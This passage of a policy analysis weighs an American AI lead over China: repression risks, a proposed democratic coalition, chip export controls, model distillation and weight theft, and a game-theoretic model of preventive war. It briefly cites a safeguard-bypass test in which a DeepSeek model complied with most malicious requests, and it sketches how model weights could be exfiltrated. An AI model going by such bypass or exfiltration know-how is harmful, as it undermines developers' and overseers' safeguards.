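A commenter under Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is about whether losing control is a bigger risk than lasting authoritarian rule. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing makes sense only if it lowers the chance of lasting authoritarian rule by more than it raises the chance of losing control. Someone who thinks racing would cut the risk of authoritarian rule by 30 percentage points and raise the risk of losing control by 10 would therefore favor it. There is little evidence for those numbers or for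 the reverse, which may be why the argument has changed so few minds.

### Repression without human enforcers

Dictators rely on people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and the people given these orders sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that this has limited how repressive autocracies can be and that AI could remove the limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and an AI that reads all electronic communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government. Personal AI agents could shape people's opinions over years. Aschenbrenner adds that a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force would end the risk of coups and popular uprisings, so a dictatorship with superintelligence might last indefinitely, unlike past dictatorships, which all ended eventually.

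Human reluctance has sometimes been a weak protection against repression. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army crushed the protests without him. But a ruler has to worry that many soldiers will refuse at once, and machines would remove that worry. The argument that AI could make repression easier to carry out and harder to end seems right.

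It is less clear that a democratic lead would stop authoritarian governments from using AI to repress their own people. Anthropic describes how security agencies in Xinjiang have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress people on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. They did this without the most advanced AI. A government whose AI is a year behind that of its foreign rivals can still have far better AI than its citizens do. Amodei accepts much of this point and warns that the world could split into several autocratic spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each able to repress its own people but not to conquer the others.

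A lead could therefore help protect democracies from conquest or coercion without freeing anyone in China. To prevent repression there, the democracies would have to keep China so short of compute that it could not run mass surveillance, or pressure Beijing into changing how it governs. Either would be much more ambitious than staying a year ahead.

### Whether democratic checks would survive

The best case for trusting democracies is that they let people experiment, compete and correct mistakes, while a dictator with superintelligence could make a mistake permanent. This argument does not require democracies to have the right values. Aschenbrenner says he trusts their system because he does not know what the right values are.

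But democracies also depend on human enforcers. Soldiers help protect the constitution when they refuse unlawful orders that a drone might obey. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies, because AI tools need so few operators that a handful of people could get around the usual safeguards. He would ban governments from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda.

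In June Amodei proposed more safeguards. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, and governments could not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people. The law would stop agencies from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis. Anyone facing adverse government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Most of these proposals need legislation, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely.

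America's democracy score fell sharply in 2025, which is awkward for the argument. The United States still scores far higher than China, but checks on power would have to hold for as long as the lead lasts, and a durable lead would have to survive several changes of government. Aschenbrenner expects that anyone would struggle to resist using such power, and says only that he hopes the American constitutional tradition will prevail.

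Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls the division into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic and points to recent American aggression abroad. Its language is polemical, but the difficulty is real, because elections and courts mainly protect a country's own people. A Brazilian, for example, has no vote on how Washington uses its AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* raises a worry about domestic use, because Claude runs in classified networks through partners such as Palantir, a software company that also helps American immigration authorities track down migrants. This shows how close a tool for national defence can be to domestic policing, though it does not show that Claude takes part in the tracking.

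Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that somebody will have this power and that a flawed democracy is still the safest holder available. That reply is reasonable if the only alternative is China, but weaker if states could share or limit the power.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic describes two possible worlds in 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. They differ because of what the US government does in 2026.

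| | Commanding American lead | Neck-and-neck competition |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's policy | Closes loopholes in chip controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models | Leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls |
| Gap in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| World market | American AI supports the global economy, and Chinese firms compete in only a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
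| Cybersecurity | Democracies make it harder for Chinese hackers to enter and stay in their networks | Chinese hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure |
| Rules | Democracies set them and gain leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments shape them |

The gap in the second scenario is close to today's, so the warning is mainly about what that gap would mean once AI is much more powerful, and about China deploying its models faster.

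The two scenarios leave out several obvious possibilities. China could catch up despite strict controls, the United States could build a large lead and then abuse it, or the leading country could lose control of its AI. Presenting only two scenarios makes Anthropic's recommendations look more decisive than they probably are, and the company does not estimate how likely either scenario is. It also says that the competition has no end point, so even in the good scenario democracies would have to keep defending their lead.

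### Whether a lead brings better terms

Anthropic says that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. The example of states A and B gives some support for this, because they refused a freeze only while they disagreed about how far ahead A would be without one. If tighter controls led both to expect A to be 18 months ahead, neither would lose relative position under a freeze that held the lead at 18 months, and even a small reduction in danger would make the freeze worth accepting.

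A clear lead could thus end a dispute about who will win. However, B would be agreeing to stay about 18 months behind, which it could tolerate only if a lead of that size did not threaten its survival. If B thought it did, B might do something drastic before the gap opened. B would also have to believe that A would keep its promises after B had stopped competing.

Early nuclear history casts doubt on the premise that a country with a technological lead can get its rivals to accept limits on the technology. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, a more complete lead than most people now expect in AI, yet Stalin rejected its plan for international control and built a bomb. A defender of the premise could say that Washington never seriously used its monopoly as a threat, but a plan to use AI superiority that way would give the rival more reason to be afraid.

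Beijing would be asked to accept more than arms control. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagined putting an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, in everyone's pocket, where no dictator could block it. Even if the Chinese leadership were sure that nobody planned to invade, it could still see such a lead as a threat to its rule, much as Metternich feared political change in neighbouring states.

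China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials who call chip controls futile are trying to influence American policy. They may well be, but they could also sincerely object to the controls. Anthropic also warns that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. An American company built it first, and one Chinese cybersecurity analyst responded that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. An official in Beijing can likewise argue that Washington could use the model to penetrate Chinese infrastructure.

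Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and that its concern is with authoritarian governments. The distinction is fair, but it is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

### The coalition proposed in June 2026

Amodei's proposed coalition is the most detailed version of the strategy. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. He praises two American bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step and wants allied democracies to consider similar measures.

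Members would also coordinate their rules on dangerous AI. Under his plan for the United States, independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Compatible standards abroad would make the rules more effective and less burdensome for companies. Police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to make biological weapons.

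For mutual defence, members would share intelligence and make sure that together they produced enough AI-powered drones and cyberdefences and had enough computing capacity for classified work. Amodei does not say whether an attack on one member would count as an attack on all, as it does in NATO. The economic part of the plan includes aligning the approval of new medicines, spreading AI's benefits to developing countries, and coordinating support if AI causes a jobs crisis.

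To join, a government would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones Amodei proposes for the United States. Because this condition concerns how a government uses AI, a country would not necessarily have to be a full democracy. The 2024 entente offered AI's benefits in exchange for supporting a strategy to promote democracy. The new coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

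That last promise is hard to reconcile with the entry condition. Amodei does not say who would decide whether a member's police are using AI to spy on the public, or what would happen to a member that broke the standards after joining. The hardest case would be the United States, because the other members would depend on its chips and could hardly expel it.

### What other states would gain by joining

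Some allies already have bargaining power. Companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and a policy of denial needs their cooperation. By joining a coalition, these allies would lose Chinese customers but gain shared defence, shared technology and some say over the rules. Many of them already have American chips and protection, though, so they would most want a guarantee that Washington could not withdraw either in a trade dispute. Amodei's proposal contains no such guarantee.

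A non-aligned country such as India would have a different choice, because it can already download a Chinese model that is a few months behind the frontier. That may be good enough for a hospital or a tax office, but perhaps not for a cyberdefence agency, since attackers could have the newer model. Membership would therefore be most attractive as protection. It would be much less attractive if India had to give up Chinese equipment or take a side in a conflict it has tried to stay out of.

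Saudi Arabia would test the entry condition. If the coalition admitted it without serious safeguards, the rule against repression would mean little. If the coalition refused, the Saudis could turn to Chinese suppliers. The coalition will face this choice more often as it tries to expand.

Amodei compared the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The precedent is mixed, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. AI models have more uses than reactors, so a coalition that shares them widely will have trouble controlling how its partners use them.

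### Dangers that cross the coalition's borders

Ryan (2026) raises a different objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute. A biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped control, would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Managing such dangers requires inspection wherever the risks are, and the countries that have to obey the rules need a part in writing them. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and cyberdefences and would be among the most exposed.

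Anthropic's own evidence strengthens this objection. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In a US government test using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test measured only one kind of safety, and newer models may do better. But if Chinese labs have the weakest safeguards, rules that leave them out will miss much of the danger.

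Ryan would start a United Nations process on verification, give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards, and put the power to restrict the most dangerous systems in a body broader than any one coalition. Ryan concedes that verification is hard. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected a text that had taken years to negotiate. Ryan takes this as a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to doubt that a universal body would act quickly, and there may not be a decade available for talks on AI.

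A club of democracies and a wider agreement could coexist if they dealt with different things. The democracies could keep their best chips to themselves and still work with China against bioterrorism. Amodei, who is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. The two efforts would still interfere with each other, since China has less reason to admit inspectors from governments that are trying to hold its laboratories back.

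### Who profits from the argument

The people who make this case often stand to gain from it. The Next Web observes that Altman's plan to spread American AI to friendly countries also describes OpenAI's potential market, and that Anthropic benefits if being cautious and hard to copy becomes a commercial advantage. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for general AI alongside his essays. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulations that would hurt open models, and David Sacks accused the company of fearmongering while he was advising President Trump on AI.

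A financial interest does not make an argument wrong, and some of Anthropic's proposals would cost it money. Mandatory testing could delay its products, and a government could block them. Ryan credits Amodei for supporting binding rules that a developer would normally want to avoid.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a bigger problem where the policy would also weaken a competitor. Export controls and measures against copying would hold back the Chinese labs that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and Anthropic tells Washington that they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is the claim in the argument that most needs checking by people who do not sell AI.

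## Keeping a lead by denying rivals chips and models

The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic promises depends on denial, meaning measures that keep chips, chipmaking tools or models from a rival. AI is a good target for denial because frontier models need enormous numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. But China already trains models only months behind the best, and export rules can't stop its researchers from having good ideas. Denial can probably slow China down, but people disagree about how much and about how Beijing will respond.

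### Five routes to close

An advanced AI chip depends on companies in several countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Almost all of that memory comes from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, and one American company, Micron. Each step is a chokepoint, because a government that can block it can hold back production of the finished chips.

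China cannot legally buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Anthropic's head of national security told the Senate that without them China struggles to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation or better at scale (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). TSMC has mass-produced 7-nanometre chips since 2018. Chinese chipmakers can partly make up for the lack of EUV with older deep ultraviolet machines, so Anthropic wants tighter controls on those too, and on their servicing. Even if a Chinese factory solved its lithography problem, it would still lack enough high-bandwidth memory for its processors.

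A country that cannot make enough chips has other ways to get computing power, or to get the models themselves. A full policy of denial therefore has to close five routes:

1. Making chips at home, which controls on chipmaking tools and memory restrict.
2. Buying chips abroad, which sales limits and action against smugglers restrict.
3. Renting chips in overseas data centres, which limits on remote access restrict.
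4. Training on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), which the stronger model's developer tries to detect and block.
5. Stealing the model's files, which only the developer's own security can prevent.

Closing one route to advanced AI makes the others more valuable. A lab that cannot buy chips will pay more to rent them, and if it cannot rent them either, it has more reason to copy or steal models.

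To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it huge numbers of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This saves much of the cost of producing good training data. The stronger model's developer can shut down accounts that behave like automated data collectors. It can also give suspicious accounts subtly altered answers that are less useful for training, though innocent customers who look suspicious would then get worse answers too.

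Theft is more serious, because the thief gets the model itself and not an imitation. A model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, are a file that anyone with enough chips can run. A model with 3 trillion weights, at one byte each, is a 3-terabyte file. A thief could copy it in under seven hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the lab capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, copying would take about five weeks, and the lab would have time to notice. A cap does not stop an employee from walking out with the file on a drive, so labs also have to limit who can access it.

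### The rules since October 2022

The present controls began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just under the limits, and BIS lowered the limits a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. China still cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the US government allows sales of the previous generation's H200 case by case, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

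Until 19 November 2026, the controls covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance could therefore train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, as the Financial Times reported. A BIS rule that took effect that day requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

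"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of a chip's power. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Chinese firms are reportedly using the equivalent of about one million H100s remotely in foreign data centres this year. To stay below the threshold, they would have to spread that computing over some 1,300 sites that don't work together, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. The rule therefore covers nearly all large-scale training. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers at this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

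BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it fears that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt. The remote-access rule depends on what the supplier knows, a weakness that gives Chinese firms a reason to rent through intermediaries. In the same rule, BIS abolished the export-control category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. This probably has little effect on theft, because thieves would ignore licence requirements anyway.

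Action against distillation has been less formal. In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies evaded American labs' ban on Chinese users through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations". Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

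The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which is a stronger claim than saying the companies use it. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They may have meant later versions of V3. Even if this is a mistake, it does not refute the general accusation, which American labs have made repeatedly from their own records.

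China's Ministry of Commerce replied that distillation is normal practice and that American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). However, Chinese labs publish many of their models for anyone to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. The US government accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, called it vital to open innovation and objected only to doing it covertly and at large scale, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

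Congress may soon tighten the controls on chips and tools. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) described three bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act is about chipmaking equipment such as ASML's.
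- The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location, which would make smuggling harder.

### Signs that denial slows China

The best recent evidence comes from people inside the Chinese industry. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with Moonshot say the company normally leaves six months between major releases, but expects to leave 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source partly blamed American safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

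If Moonshot released models every 12 months instead of every six, the effect on the American lead would depend on how much each release improved. Suppose each model still launches two months behind the frontier, and the gap then grows by a month every month until the next launch. Moonshot would be eight months behind on average instead of five, so denial would add three months to the lead, far short of what Anthropic promises. But if each release brings only as much improvement as before and takes twice as long, Moonshot makes six months of progress a year and falls another six months behind every year. That could produce a lead of more than a year by 2028. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests a gap of up to nine months.

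Chinese executives have complained about chips for years. Anthropic quotes one at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to face up to its gap in key technologies. Executives who want subsidies have a reason to exaggerate, and nearly every AI company wants more chips than it can get. Even so, losing access to most of the world's best chips very likely makes some difference to companies that compete on models.

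The chip rental market may already show an effect. The Business Times notes that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. Renting Nvidia's B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, and the price later fell by 7%. A fall would be expected if Chinese customers had started to leave, though rental prices move for many reasons.

### Leaks and substitutes

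Chip smuggling is widespread. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 60,000 chips. Prosecutors are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped move chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Chinese firms reportedly rent far more capacity abroad, equivalent to a million H100s. Stopping these rentals should therefore matter more than catching any single smuggler, unless it drives more companies to smuggle.

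Distillation weakens chip controls in a different way, by reducing the computing power that a follower needs. It helps most with the kinds of systems that chip controls restrict least. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small, specialised systems that can run locally, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. Such systems need few chips, so controls that hold back the next flagship model might hardly affect them.

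Scarcity also gives Chinese labs a reason to be efficient. The German broadcaster DW reported in July that Kimi K3 matched or beat Claude Fable 5 on some tests with far less computing power. Z.AI says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models about three to four times as large. It is hard to know how much of this efficiency comes from better engineering and how much from distillation. The American agencies argue that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But scarcity also leaves Chinese labs less computing power for the experiments that lead to efficient methods. Those methods also spread, so a lab with more chips can use them to build an even better model.

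In the long run, the most important substitute would be Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favours looser controls. The main argument for this is that a sales ban gives Huawei customers it could not otherwise win, who then fund the development of better Huawei chips and write software for them. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls. This shows that the Chinese government wanted independence anyway, but the controls may still have made a difference, because a private company that could buy Nvidia's chips had much less reason to help Huawei improve.

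A ban on chip sales works better when combined with a ban on chipmaking tools. If China could buy advanced lithography machines, a ban on chip sales would mainly protect Huawei from competition. Without the machines, Huawei has eager customers but cannot make enough chips for them. Its output is projected to halve relative to Nvidia's next year, which suggests that Chinese substitutes are still losing ground. But this ratio does not measure how fast Chinese engineers are learning to build their own tools, and a breakthrough there would weaken the whole policy.

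### What nobody can observe

Chhabra told senators that the important question was where the United States would be without the controls, not whether they had been perfect. This is the right question, but nobody can answer it with much confidence. Today's gap doesn't show how large the gap would have been without the controls. If Chinese models are now four months behind, the controls have added four months to the American lead if the two countries would otherwise be level, but only one month if Chinese models would have been three months behind anyway.

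The record since 2022 does not show which of them is right. The gap between American and Chinese models has stayed small while the controls have grown stricter. The controls may have failed, or China might have overtaken the United States without them. The full effect of a control also arrives late, because chips that Chinese firms bought before a ban keep working for years. If AI comes to do most AI research, a shortage of chips may matter far more than it has so far.

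The November rule offers a better test than most because it cuts off a large supply at a known date. A slowdown in Chinese releases after February 2027 would be evidence that the controls work. But American labs have tightened their defences against distillation in the same months, and both the controls and those defences have already contributed to Z.AI's delay, so researchers would disagree about which measure caused the slowdown. If releases don't slow, they will disagree about whether intermediaries and smugglers replaced the lost supply.

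### Sellers and buyers

Both sides of the American debate have money at stake. Nvidia and ASML want to sell to China. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that got an earlier chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package. According to The Business Times, Congress was moved this time by bipartisan anger at Huang over possible smuggling and a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who American officials allege is a Chinese spy. The scandal may have changed the votes, but it isn't evidence of how much an 18-month ban would slow Chinese AI.

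Controls weaken American AI labs' Chinese competitors and leave more chips for the American labs to buy or rent, perhaps at lower prices. Cheap Chinese models threaten these labs' business. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist whom DW interviewed, thinks that for 98% of customers a slightly better model is not worth 10 to 20 times the price. Given these commercial interests, it is not surprising that much of the detailed case for denial comes from Anthropic, one of the American labs.

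Some of the numbers used to argue for denying China chips need checking. Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American designers probably produced a hundred times as much. Together, those figures imply a ratio of about 400 to 1 in new computing power, while the 2026 comparison between Nvidia and Huawei gives 25 to 1. The two estimates cover different years and sets of companies, but that doesn't seem enough to explain a sixteenfold difference. Both still show a large American advantage. Nvidia's figures deserve the same scrutiny when it argues that sales to China are harmless.

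### Rare earths and Taiwan

China also controls supplies that its rivals need. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In October 2025, just after Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies already on it, Beijing announced rare earth controls that would have covered many foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce, and each government suspended its new measure for a year.

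This episode suggests that China can hurt the United States in return for denying it technology. It also complicates the military case for the policy, because a shortage of magnets could hold back American missile production while a shortage of chips holds back Chinese AI. Each country can build substitutes for what the other withholds, but mines, refineries and lithography machines all take years to build, and in the meantime each can hurt the other. In July, Chow (2026) reported China's objections to the bills now before Congress in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In September, the Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

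Taiwan is the more dangerous chokepoint, since China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. When Chinese companies could freely buy TSMC's best chips, a war that wrecked TSMC's factories would have hurt both China and the United States. Now that they cannot, China would lose less if the factories stopped, and a larger share of the loss would fall on the United States and its allies. A blockade of Taiwan would also let China halt the growth of American computing power without attacking an American laboratory. If American computing power stopped growing, China could catch up in about 28 months by expanding its own at the recent worldwide pace. It probably could not expand that fast on Huawei's chips alone, but it would still be narrowing the gap.

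Other facts make an attack less attractive. China could not capture the factories and keep them running, because they need machines, spare parts and engineers from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. TSMC's importance also gives Washington a stronger reason to defend Taiwan. That reason will weaken as TSMC makes more advanced chips in America, which would make the United States less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan but might leave the island less safe. China's reasons for wanting Taiwan long predate AI, and it would lose far more than chips in a war. Denial therefore probably changes the risk of war only a little in ordinary times. It could change the risk much more in a crisis if Beijing believed that computing power over the next two years would decide the balance of power.

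### Slowing a rival or threatening it

Delaying a rival's access to a capability threatens its security only if it cannot protect itself in the meantime. Chinese companies would lose money if they got a better coding assistant a year late. But if American agencies had a model that could find flaws in China's power grid a year before China had one, China would be exposed for that year. A single general-purpose model can do both jobs, so a chip rule that causes the commercial delay also causes the military one, even if that was not the intent.

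American policy would do little to help Beijing tell the two aims apart. The remote-access rule depends on where a company is headquartered, not what it does with the chips, so it applies equally to a chatbot developer and a weapons laboratory. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule on "American Super Intelligence Technology". Chhabra told senators that the main policy question was how to keep China behind for as long as possible. A Chinese official who reads these statements can reasonably conclude that Washington wants a permanent advantage in the technology that matters most.

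Washington could make its aims look more limited by saying how large a lead it considers enough, allowing more chips for hospitals and universities, or naming the conditions under which it would lift the controls. The AI Overwatch Act does none of this, and its 18-month period is a minimum. Narrower controls would also be easier to get around, because the chips in a hospital's data centre can train a military model just as well. Making the controls less threatening is therefore likely to make them less effective.

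Beijing's public complaints are so far mostly economic. The Ministry of Commerce accuses the United States of seeking technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power, but in the same statement it offers to discuss AI through the dialogue the two presidents agreed to hold. A government that expected an attack would probably be less interested in talking, though public statements are weak evidence of what leaders fear in private. Beijing can tolerate being several months behind as long as it thinks the gap is survivable and it may still catch up. If it stopped believing either, it would find the chip controls already in force far more threatening.

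## Why a rival might attack before it falls behind

A government that expects to be at its rival's mercy in two years may decide to use force while it still can. This is called a preventive attack. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state makes because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. Doubt about what Washington would do once it was much stronger would be enough to give Beijing a preventive motive, even if nobody there believed that Washington planned a war this year.

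### Promises that a stronger state cannot make

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they disagree about who would win and have no safe way to resolve the disagreement. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a plan, but revealing them to the Russians would have spoiled the plan.

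Fearon's other main reason applies even when both sides agree about everything. Suppose A and B both know that A will be far stronger next year. Both might like a deal in which A leaves B's share alone, but next year A will be able to take more, and no court will stop it. B therefore can't rely on A's promise, even if A means it today. This is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a believable promise about what it will do once it is stronger.

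Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. Some disputes are dangerous because the disputed object is a source of strength, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Advanced chips are also a source of strength. If state A offers state B chips to compensate it for falling behind, B gets stronger, and A has to worry about what B will do with them.

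Better information does not solve a commitment problem and can even make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Germany if it really wanted to annex land in the east.

### When fighting now beats waiting

A simple model shows how large the shift has to be. A and B dispute a good that yields a benefit worth 1 every period, forever. A would win a war today with probability p, and after the shift with probability p + Δ. Both value a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit now, so owning the whole good forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). War today would do B harm worth c_B, and war after the shift would do A harm worth c_A.

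If B fights today, it wins everything with probability 1 − p and pays its costs:

(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c_B

If B waits, the most it can get today is the whole good, worth 1. From the next period on, A can secure (p + Δ)/(1 − δ) − c_A by fighting, so it won't settle for less. At best B keeps the rest, and waiting is worth at most:

1 + δ[(1 − p − Δ)/(1 − δ) + c_A]

B prefers war today if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

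δΔ > (1 − δ)(p + c_B + δc_A)

If p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and c_B = 3, the good is worth 10 in total, and a war today would cost B almost a third of that. The shift can be at most 0.5, because A is certain to win once p reaches 1.

| Leader's cost of a later war (c_A) | Shift needed for B to prefer war now | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | No |
| 2 | 0.59 | No |
| 1 | 0.49 | Only if A becomes almost certain to win |
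| 0 | 0.39 | Yes |

Whether B attacks now can depend on how much a later war would cost A. Suppose the shift is complete, so that B would certainly lose a later war. If that war would still cost A 3, A would let B keep up to 3 to avoid it, and waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to B. Fighting today is worth only 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, so B waits. If the technology lets A win at no cost, A has no reason to leave B anything. Waiting is then worth only 1 to B, so B fights today.

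A lead is therefore most provocative when the leader could expect to suffer little in a later war. An American lead that improved drones and doubled economic growth, but left China able to destroy American cities, would keep c_A very high. A lead that might remove China's nuclear deterrent would cut c_A towards zero. Some supporters of a democratic lead hope for this advantage, but in this model it also gives China the strongest reason to attack.

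No possible shift makes war worthwhile for B if fighting today would cost it 4 or more, even when c_A is zero.

In the model, the shift in power happens all at once. If A's chance of winning instead rose from 0.5 to 1 in ten equal steps, A could compensate B along the way. Before the first step, waiting could be worth about 5 to B, compared with 2 for fighting. A slow change is therefore much safer than a sudden one of the same size, which is why the doubling times discussed earlier matter for war as well as for competition.

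The model also assumes that the winner of a war takes everything forever, and that A can offer no more today than the whole good. If A could give B something lasting that A could not take back, B might accept being weaker. Real attackers often have more limited aims than the model allows, and may hope that the enemy will settle.

Powell describes a separate motive for attacking, which can exist even when the balance of power isn't shifting. Deterring a rival costs money every year the threat lasts, and a state may decide that one war to remove it would be cheaper. An AI race that lasted decades could give either side this motive.

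### Doubts about whether the shift is coming

Unlike B in the example, a government watching another country's AI laboratories does not know that a shift in power is coming. If power would have stayed even anyway, B would have fought a terrible war for no reason.

Suppose B thinks a complete shift will happen with probability q. A would lose nothing by fighting a later war if the shift happens, and would lose 3 if it doesn't. On the most generous terms A could offer, waiting is worth 1 to B if the shift happens and 8.2 if it doesn't, so B fights only if q is above 86%. If B expects a half share for as long as power stays even, the threshold falls to two thirds. Both thresholds are high for a technology whose military effects nobody has seen.

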